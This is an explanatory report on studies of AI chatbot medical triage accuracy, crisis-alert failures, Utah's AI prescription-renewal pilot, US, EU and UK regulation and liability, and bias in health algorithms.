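Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York collected 960 triage recommendations from ChatGPT Health between January 9 and 11, 2026, days after OpenAI launched it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender and included or left out an obstacle to getting care and a remark from a friend or relative who played the symptoms down. Race and gender made no detectable difference. The team logged the model as a version of GPT-5 mini, which is smaller and older than the models OpenAI offers now.

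ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians set the right level using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level, with these results:

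| Right answer | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency room now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The over-triage in the top row is more reasonable than it looks, because 50 of those 83 answers concerned blood in the urine after exercise or rectal bleeding in a young adult, and many doctors would want to see patients with either. ChatGPT Health sent 34% of the home-care patients to a doctor when it had normal test results, but 95% when it had only symptoms, which are all that most people at home can supply.

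Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sent nobody to the emergency room who didn't need to go. That can't be right, because it chose the emergency room in 35 of 160 answers for patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours.

The friend's or relative's remark affected only borderline cases, where the physicians had accepted either of two neighboring urgency levels. In those cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with the remark and 3.3% without it. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), higher than the ratio of about 4.5 calculated from the two percentages alone, because the statistical model compares answers to the same vignette. Only 3 of the 480 borderline answers were less urgent than the physicians would accept, so the remark rarely made the advice unsafe. In clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage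 was slightly less common with the remark (13% against 18%), but the difference could be due to chance.

### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 64 emergency answers came from four vignettes, two versions each of two scenarios. One patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic and can kill. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis patient in 5 of 32. In all 33 of those answers, it chose the 24–48 hour option.

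The 16 variants of a vignette are nearly the same story, so results from them show little about emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 answers. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% estimates how many real emergencies it would miss, because the researchers did not choose the six to match the mix of emergencies that people bring to a chatbot.

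The asthma failure is still troubling. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen was low, their peak flow (how hard they could blow out) was about 60% of their best, and their carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which in an asthma attack can mean the breathing muscles are tiring. ChatGPT Health often recognized the trouble and then reassured the patient, for example because they could still speak in full sentences, although waiting until they can't is waiting too long.

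### Crisis messages for suicidal users

ChatGPT Health is meant to show a banner with the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline when a user is at high risk. The researchers tested seven scenarios of suicidal thinking, each in two versions with 16 variants per version, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. For one patient who had a suicide method in mind, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message gave only symptoms and never when the message also included test results.

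The banner appeared in 17% of answers to patients with a method in mind, 24% of answers to those with active thoughts but no method, and 6% of answers to the patient with passive thoughts of death. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Mount Sinai that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but "erratic" fits the data better, because nearly all of the appearances came from two scenarios and a few different cases could have reversed the order. The safety feature is broken in either case, because it switches off when a user pastes in normal blood results.

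The written advice, which is separate from the banner, did better. In the two psychiatric scenarios with a single right answer, it was not urgent enough in 1 of 64 responses.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports the company's reasons, which were that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time while OpenAI worked on its safety.

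The first point is a fair criticism of the test, because the prompt required the chatbot to rely only on the message, pick one letter, and answer even if it would normally ask something first. But follow-up questions help only if the model uses the answers well. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in conversations between nurses and emergency patients, and found that the models' triage did not improve after the patient's opening complaint. Real users also leave out facts that the vignettes supplied, as the Oxford experiment showed.

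OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in replies from GPT-5.5 Instant than in those from older models or other physicians. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the physicians rated written replies, so the results don't show how many users with emergencies reached hospital in time.

### The replication

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the 52% depended on the exam-style prompt. The team, mostly at Macquarie University in Sydney, ran the 60 original vignettes through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt and three alternatives that changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both. Two language models converted each free-text answer into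 one of the four levels.

| Question and answer format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, choose a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style wording, choose a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The drop in under-triage from 52% to 17% in the first row cannot be attributed to newer models, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On that variant, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies and got 80.0% of all 60 vignettes right, about the same as the newer models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health themselves because it was not available in their region.

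The results for each emergency show where the misses came from:

| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Newer models, original prompt | Newer models, patient-style wording, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

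The last column uses the first of the two judging models. The second was a little more lenient, and the 50% is the average of their results.

### Why the scale and the answer format matter

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "go to the ER now", so the judging models had to use one or the other, and they rated these answers as "within 24–48 hours".

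The answers were also conditional. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, the typical answer was that this looked like ketoacidosis, that the patient should check their glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day, and that they should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. That means the emergency department for someone without a meter and a same-day appointment for someone with normal readings. The advice is sensible in both cases, but the judges had been told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so the answer counted as a miss. About 60% of all free-text answers contained a condition of this type, and 37% included a question that the patient had no chance to answer in the test.

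When models had to choose a letter for the same message, they all chose the emergency room. The advice may have been the same and only the scoring different, or having to commit to one option may have made the models more cautious. Because each format produced a new answer, the study cannot separate these two explanations, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge.

The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case the team wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25, while two Claude models recommended it all 25 times in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded from such results that natural conversation fixes triage errors. The team withdrew that general claim after the replication on the original vignettes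 gave results in the opposite direction.

The physicians' answer key is also open to dispute. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient with only symptoms needed an emergency room, and rated 20 of 23 sampled answers safe. But this was one doctor reviewing a small sample chosen to include hard cases, while the three Mount Sinai physicians worked from published guidelines.

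The evidence supports a narrower concern than the headline suggested. Newer models still tended to under-triage a patient with worsening asthma who had no measurements to report, whichever format the researchers used. Across all 60 vignettes, free-text answers were judged not urgent enough about three times as often when the patient had no measurements as when they did (103 judgments against 34), and people at home mostly have none. Conditional advice also works only if users read to the end, check what they are told to check, and act on the result, and neither study tested whether patients do this. The replication did not examine the crisis banners.

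### Tests that measure both kinds of error

CARE-Bench, the benchmark in which models rarely asked for missing information, also measured how often they misjudged urgency. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 patient messages, 51 of which needed urgent care. "Urgent" here includes same-day care, so "be seen today" counts as correct, though it counted as a miss in the replication.

With no special instructions, the models missed between 5.9% and 86.3% of urgent cases and wrongly advised urgent care in 1.8% to 26.6% of non-urgent cases. HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, missed the largest share of urgent cases, so medical training does not guarantee good triage. With an added instruction to be brief and safe, GPT-5.5's miss rate fell from 15.7% to 9.8%, but Gemini Flash Lite's rose from 5.9% to 19.6%.

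With 51 urgent cases, one more miss changes a model's miss rate by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers cut answers off at 300 tokens, roughly 225 words, which may have affected 14% of the answers given without instructions. The cutoff could remove the most important sentence from a long answer.

The models did better once patients had disclosed everything. On the public half of the test, average accuracy was 59.2% on the final message in each case and 46.5% on all messages. That supports OpenAI's argument about follow-up questions, though final messages also contain a different mix of cases. The result also fits poorly with the finding from emergency departments that extra evidence didn't help.

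Chatbots missed psychiatric emergencies much less often. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the models, mostly in March 2026, on 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours. This was often because the patient had no active suicidal intent or current violence, even though the patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe. The models rated their confidence as high in all 23 errors.

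Almost all the other errors overstated the urgency. The models over-triaged 54% of routine cases, 80% of those that needed assessment within a week, and 48% of those that needed it within 24–48 hours. Some of these errors are debatable, because two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time. The pattern held when the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead of one of the four levels. Sensitivity to emergencies was then 96.2%, so the answer format mattered much less here than in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. One reason may be that this prompt asked when any assessment should happen, which leaves less to interpret.

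The 5.5% figure is probably optimistic for real use. Another language model wrote the messages, which contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to write that much or that clearly. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more often. The models ranked cases in much the same order of urgency and differed mainly in the cut-offs they used to assign urgency levels. This makes the problem partly fixable. A simple rule that adjusted each model's levels improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies.

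### The cost per 1,000 conversations

Suppose 1,000 people describe a symptom to a chatbot, and 20 of them (2%) need urgent care. The 2% is hypothetical, as nobody has measured the true share. Applying the error rates from CARE-Bench without special instructions gives:

| Model | Urgent cases missed, out of 20 | Sent urgently without need, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1 | 261 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 179 |
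| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 99 |
| Gemini Pro | 9 | 27 |

Replacing Gemini Pro with GPT-5.4 Mini would catch about 8 more urgent cases and send about 233 more people to urgent care for nothing, or 30 needless visits for each case caught. Many people would accept that price if the case is a stroke. But the price depends on how rare emergencies are:

needless visits per extra case caught = [extra false alarm rate × (1 − share of emergencies)] ÷ [extra detection rate × share of emergencies]

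The cautious model's false alarm rate is 23.8 percentage points higher than the relaxed model's, and its detection rate is 39.2 points higher. If 0.5% of the conversations were emergencies, the cautious model would cause about 121 extra needless visits for each extra emergency it caught. If 10% were, it would cause 5 or 6. A health service that considered a missed emergency 100 times as bad as a needless visit would therefore prefer the cautious model if 2% of conversations were emergencies, but the relaxed one if 0.5% were.

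The table is based on the assumption that everyone follows the chatbot's advice. Some people with chest pain will go to hospital whatever they read, and some told to go will stay at home. The false alarm rates may also be higher than those in everyday use, because a typical question to a chatbot is probably milder than a typical case in the benchmark. Needless visits still cost money and lengthen the queue for people with real emergencies.

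### Nurses and older symptom checkers

A person worried at night could already call a nurse line or use a symptom checker, a program that asks fixed questions and suggests what to do, but neither is close to perfect. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 of these programs on 45 vignettes. The programs gave the right advice in 80% of emergencies, 55% of cases that needed a doctor less urgently, and 33% of cases suitable for self-care. They were therefore wrong about two-thirds of minor complaints, much as ChatGPT Health was in January 2026. Later audits, which Hua and colleagues cite, found that the weaknesses persisted.

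*Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, a 2011 review by Huibers, Smits and colleagues, found that telephone triage was safe for 97% of all real patients and 89% of those with urgent problems. When researchers had people pose as high-risk patients, it was safe only 46% of the time. This is close to ChatGPT Health's 48% on its four emergency vignettes. Researchers tend to write test cases that are dangerous and easy to miss, so both people and chatbots look worse on them than they would in ordinary use. Studies of real callers probably overstate safety, because they can miss harm that nobody reports.

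None of these studies gave the same cases to nurses and chatbots, so they can't show which is safer. The phone studies were more realistic in one way, because the person answering had to draw out the facts, while most of the chatbots received them all in one message.

Nurses on these lines usually follow written guidelines, and a chatbot can do the same. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested this on brief notes like those telephone nurses work from. A language model that gave its own opinion was right 47% of the time, and such models over-triaged up to half of the cases in one part of the test. When the software made the model choose the relevant nursing guideline and work through its questions, accuracy rose to 95% and over-triage fell to 2% or less, while under-triage stayed low. The researchers work mainly for Vstorm, the company that built the system. The test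 also supplied the facts in a written note, which the system would otherwise have to get from a frightened caller.

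## Who checks the advice, and what do the rules require?

Whether a chatbot's mistake reaches a patient depends partly on who sees the advice first. A doctor may watch the conversation, approve the advice afterwards, take only the cases the AI hands over, or play no part. The legal requirements, however, depend mostly on what the maker intends the software to do. As a result, the chatbots that most people consult have had the least official checking, even though US law is stricter about advice to patients than about advice to doctors.

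### How much a doctor is involved

Having a doctor present is the safest arrangement, but it saves the least work. In the Boston study, a physician watched every AMIE chat live, which takes at least as much of a doctor's time as interviewing the patient.

A patient can talk to an AI at midnight if a doctor can review its proposed advice the next morning. Google tested this arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). A version of AMIE called g-AMIE interviewed simulated patients by text but gave them no individual advice. It sent its findings and a proposed plan to a primary care doctor, who made the decisions. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other primary care doctors did the same under the same restriction. The overseeing doctors strongly preferred g-AMIE's work. The comparison probably favours the AI, because clinicians don't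 normally interview by typing or hold back their advice. The overseeing doctor also sees only what the AI asked about, so if it never asked whether a headache came on suddenly, nothing in the notes would show the omission.

With a doctor on call, the AI handles the cases it is sure of and hands over the rest, which works only if it is more often right when it is more confident. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters above a set confidence threshold, and in 87.0% of those below it. The system's confidence was therefore informative, unlike AMIE's in Boston. But the study included only visits about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, and a doctor on call matters most when the case is unclear.

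Finally, there may be no doctor checking the advice. The Fitbit study worked this way, as do ordinary chatbots, so when the AI underestimates how urgent a problem is, nobody corrects the error before the user sees it.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether prescriptions can be renewed with less involvement from doctors. In January 2026 the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signaled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

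In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, physicians review the first 250 patients before any renewal and the next 1,000 after renewal, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal.

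Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a physician. Reviewers agreed at once with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information on the others, which went to a second physician. At least one of the two reviewers approved 97% of the 72. Reviewers thought about 9 of the 28 handovers were overcautious.

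The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks. Only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so the rate doesn't measure how often the AI failed to gather something important. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which would help fill such gaps.

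If 3% of renewals were mistakes, 1,000 renewals would include 30 of them. Checking a random 10% would find about 3, and only after the patients already had their pills. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate the error rate, but it does little to protect individual patients.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the program immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and it warned that patients who renew without assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians similarly objected that a refill request can be when a doctor notices a worsening illness. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test with a physician reviewing every refill, which answers the objection only for the first phase.

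About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit. Neither fact shows much about the AI working alone, since it hadn't yet done so.

### When advice becomes a medical device

In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempts some decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on January 29, gives four conditions, and software must meet them all:

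1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. The professional can check the basis of each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

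Advice to patients does not meet the third condition, so software that gives it is a device. Advice for emergencies does not meet the fourth, because the clinician has no time to check it. The FDA's reason is that it expects automation bias to increase under time pressure.

The main change in January helps makers of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. Such software still counts as a device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. At a March town hall, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a tool built on an LLM can qualify if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. That may be hard to judge, because an LLM can cite a guideline, but a doctor can't easily tell whether the guideline produced the answer.

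A second January guidance covers low-risk wellness products. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device, and the FDA doesn't enforce device rules on low-risk products that link healthy habits to a lower risk of chronic disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. Wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin now get the same leniency if they present the numbers for wellness only and don't substitute for an authorized device, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call unusual for changes of this size in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

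Take the sentence "Nitrofurantoin is a suitable antibiotic for this bladder infection." Its legal status depends on where it appears:

| Where the sentence appears | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Medical encyclopedia | Not a device | Not a device |
| Doctor's software, as one of several options with sources | Not a device | Usually a device |
| Doctor's software, as the only recommendation | Device, but the FDA doesn't enforce if no other option is appropriate | Usually a device |
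| Doctor's software that also analyzes raw laboratory signals | Device | Device |
| App made to advise patients about infections | Device | Device |
| General-purpose chatbot | Depends on the maker's intended use | Depends on the maker's stated purpose |

The bottom row covers most of the advice people get. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and a maker's stated purpose carries a lot of weight. The FDA seems to doubt that such wording should be decisive. In August 2026, it opened a consultation on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (FDA, 2026). One of its questions is whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*.

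The FDA's discussion paper rates risk on two scales: how independently the software acts and how serious an error would be. Under one approach in the paper, the agency would test the finished product that people use, not just the underlying model (RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This would be an improvement, because people in the Oxford experiment did far worse than the models did on their own. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that comments closed on October 19 and that the FDA had received hundreds. There are currently no binding rules specific to these products, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

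### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied to new devices since May 2021, has no exemption like the American one for doctors' software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, and an outside body must assess it before sale. Some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler rules, which would put some software in lower-risk classes.

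The EU's AI Act adds further duties, including risk management and human oversight, for AI in devices that need an outside assessment. These duties were not yet in force in December 2026. The act originally set their start date as August 2, 2027, and the EU has since moved to delay it to August 2, 2028. A simpler duty, to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, has applied since August 2026.

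Britain still uses medical device regulations from 2002, based on older EU law. Software that advises without directly making a diagnosis often falls into the lowest class, where the maker itself declares that the product complies. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), said in 2023 that LLMs built or marketed for medical purposes are likely to be devices and that general-purpose ones are not. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in health care.

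### Who is liable

A doctor who follows bad AI advice is still answerable for negligence, because the doctor made the decision. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold the companies that make these tools responsible for them. The groups have a strong case where the doctor has no practical way to check the output.

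When no doctor is involved, the patient has to sue the company, and courts have resolved few of the legal questions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot after a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle before trial.

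The format of the advice may also matter in Europe. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader was injured, and the court ruled that wrong advice in a newspaper is not a defective product. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people will be able to claim without proving negligence, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. The directive still doesn't treat information as a product, so lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's bad answer is faulty software or only faulty information.

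Regulation can also protect companies from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval of a device blocks most state-law claims about its safety. A chatbot without that approval does not have this protection.

Utah promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its agreement with the state, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves injured patients' existing legal remedies but doesn't specify them. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, thinks it is unclear how accountable the company is for prescribing errors (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in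 Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

### Who finds out about harm

In the US, makers of medical devices must tell the FDA within 30 days about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. In the EU and Britain, they usually have 15 days to report a serious incident. British patients can also report problems themselves through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Makers of chatbots that aren't legally medical devices don't have these reporting duties.

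Utah's contract requires more in some ways. Doctronic must send monthly reports, tell users how to complain to the state, and pass on complaints and any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". Every such system has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to connect the injury to the advice. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning, for example, never saw his conversation with ChatGPT.

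### How strict should the rules be?

The argument for strict rules is that patients are badly placed to catch errors. A doctor may notice that a suggested drug is wrong for someone with kidney disease, but the patient probably won't. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that there isn't yet enough evidence to let AI triage patients with little or no clinician involvement, partly because studies exclude the emergencies and unclear cases that make triage dangerous.

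The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that would sell these tools, but its concern is valid. A rule that stops a chatbot from discussing chest pain at 2am doesn't make a doctor available. Some people would go to hospital, some would search the web, and others would wait until morning, which could be dangerous.

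How much people lose under strict rules therefore depends on what other medical advice they can get. People in Britain might lose little because they can use the NHS website, but people with no reliable health website in their language, or no doctor within reach, could lose much more.

Some rules would burden users very little. They could require companies to test their chatbots before launch on real people who give incomplete accounts of their symptoms, and to report serious harm whether or not the product is legally a medical device. Requiring a doctor's approval makes sense for prescriptions, where a few hours' delay usually does no damage, but it would defeat the purpose of a service meant to tell someone at night whether to call an ambulance.

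## Does AI work equally well for all patients?

AI does not work equally well for all patients. In the clearest case, a US program ranked people by their expected medical costs and so passed over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it chose. AI that reads medical images has done worse on dark skin. The evidence on language models conflicts. In a large 2025 test, their advice changed with a patient's race, income and housing, but a November 2026 test of pain treatment found almost no effect of race or sex. Fewer studies cover African or South Asian patients, and only some of those compare the models with local clinicians.

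### How a system comes to serve some people worse

The simplest cause is missing data. Developers train programs on the records and images of people who received care, so those who rarely saw a doctor are underrepresented. Overall accuracy then hides the problem. If a program is right for 60% of a group that makes up a twentieth of the test and 92% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still about 90%. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that a patient's race may also be missing or wrong in health records. A hospital may therefore be unable to compare groups at all.

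Programs can also learn biases from unequal care, because the "right answers" in their training data are usually diagnoses that doctors wrote down. If doctors miss a disease more often in women, the program will underestimate how often women have it, and it will still score well because the test data contain the same mistake. Instruments can also introduce bias. A pulse oximeter, the finger clip that estimates blood oxygen, is less accurate on dark skin, and any program that uses its readings inherits the error. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help with either problem.

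A third cause is that developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train the program to predict something similar that is easy to count. The best-known example used money as the stand-in.

### The algorithm that predicted spending

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and use software to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used example, which gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra help automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th could qualify if their doctor agreed, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

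The score predicted patients' future health-care costs well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients are less likely to receive treatment. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, and one sees a specialist every three months while the other can't get time off for appointments. The first will probably cost more next year, so the program would rank that person as needing more help.

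Around the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Equal spending could also mean different care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Black patients' costs came more from services such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes or high blood pressure.

Two obvious checks would have missed the bias. The program predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so it passed a test of accuracy. The share of Black patients selected would also have looked fine, since they were 12% of the 49,618 people in the study and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The bias showed up only when the researchers compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. They calculated that without the bias, 46.5% of those who qualified would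 have been Black.

The program's maker confirmed the bias on its own data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of costs and chronic illnesses, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. This shows that the problem was fixable, but not that hospitals switched to the new version. Checking for this kind of error can require relatively few patient records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method that aims to identify the biased target from the records of 1,024 patients.

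Clinicians are unlikely to notice such errors, because they see one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. An outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

A 2024 US regulation bars health-care providers from discriminating through decision tools. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that pose a risk because they use race, sex, age or similar traits as an input. The spending algorithm did not use race, so this duty might not have led anyone to check it. The American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that changing priorities and a reorganization of the department in charge made enforcement uncertain. In June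 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that a court had struck down the regulation's gender-identity provisions, while its core protections remained (HHS (2026)).

### Skin color, sex and income in image readers

In 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin cancer detection programs on 656 photographs of patients with light or dark skin. The programs' AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.61 to 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.50 to 0.57 on the darkest. The programs were poor for everyone and nearly useless for the darkest-skinned patients. Further training on these varied photographs closed the gap, which suggests that a lack of dark-skinned patients in the original training data caused much of it.

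In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that software reading chest X-rays wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black, or insured through Medicaid, the US program for people on low incomes. To check the results, the researchers used labels that other software had extracted from radiologists' reports, so some of the gap may reflect errors in those labels.

Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that corrections that made AI image readers fairer at one hospital often stopped working on another hospital's images. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, still describes systems that sometimes do worse on darker skin even when their overall accuracy looks high. None of these results shows how a program on sale in late 2026 performs, so a buyer would have to ask the maker for its accuracy by patients' skin color, sex and income.

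### Changing only the patient's description

Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same case repeatedly and changing only who the patient is. The largest such study, Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (April 2025), tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. Extra care doesn't benefit patients if it means an unnecessary operation or psychiatric assessment.

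It is less clear how often this happened. Mount Sinai's release reports that the models "occasionally" changed their decisions, while UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the recommendations "often" changed. With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so significance doesn't show how often decisions changed. Some differences may be defensible. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient with pneumonia in hospital because that patient has nowhere to recover. Ordering fewer scans for poorer patients with the same symptoms is much harder to defend. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

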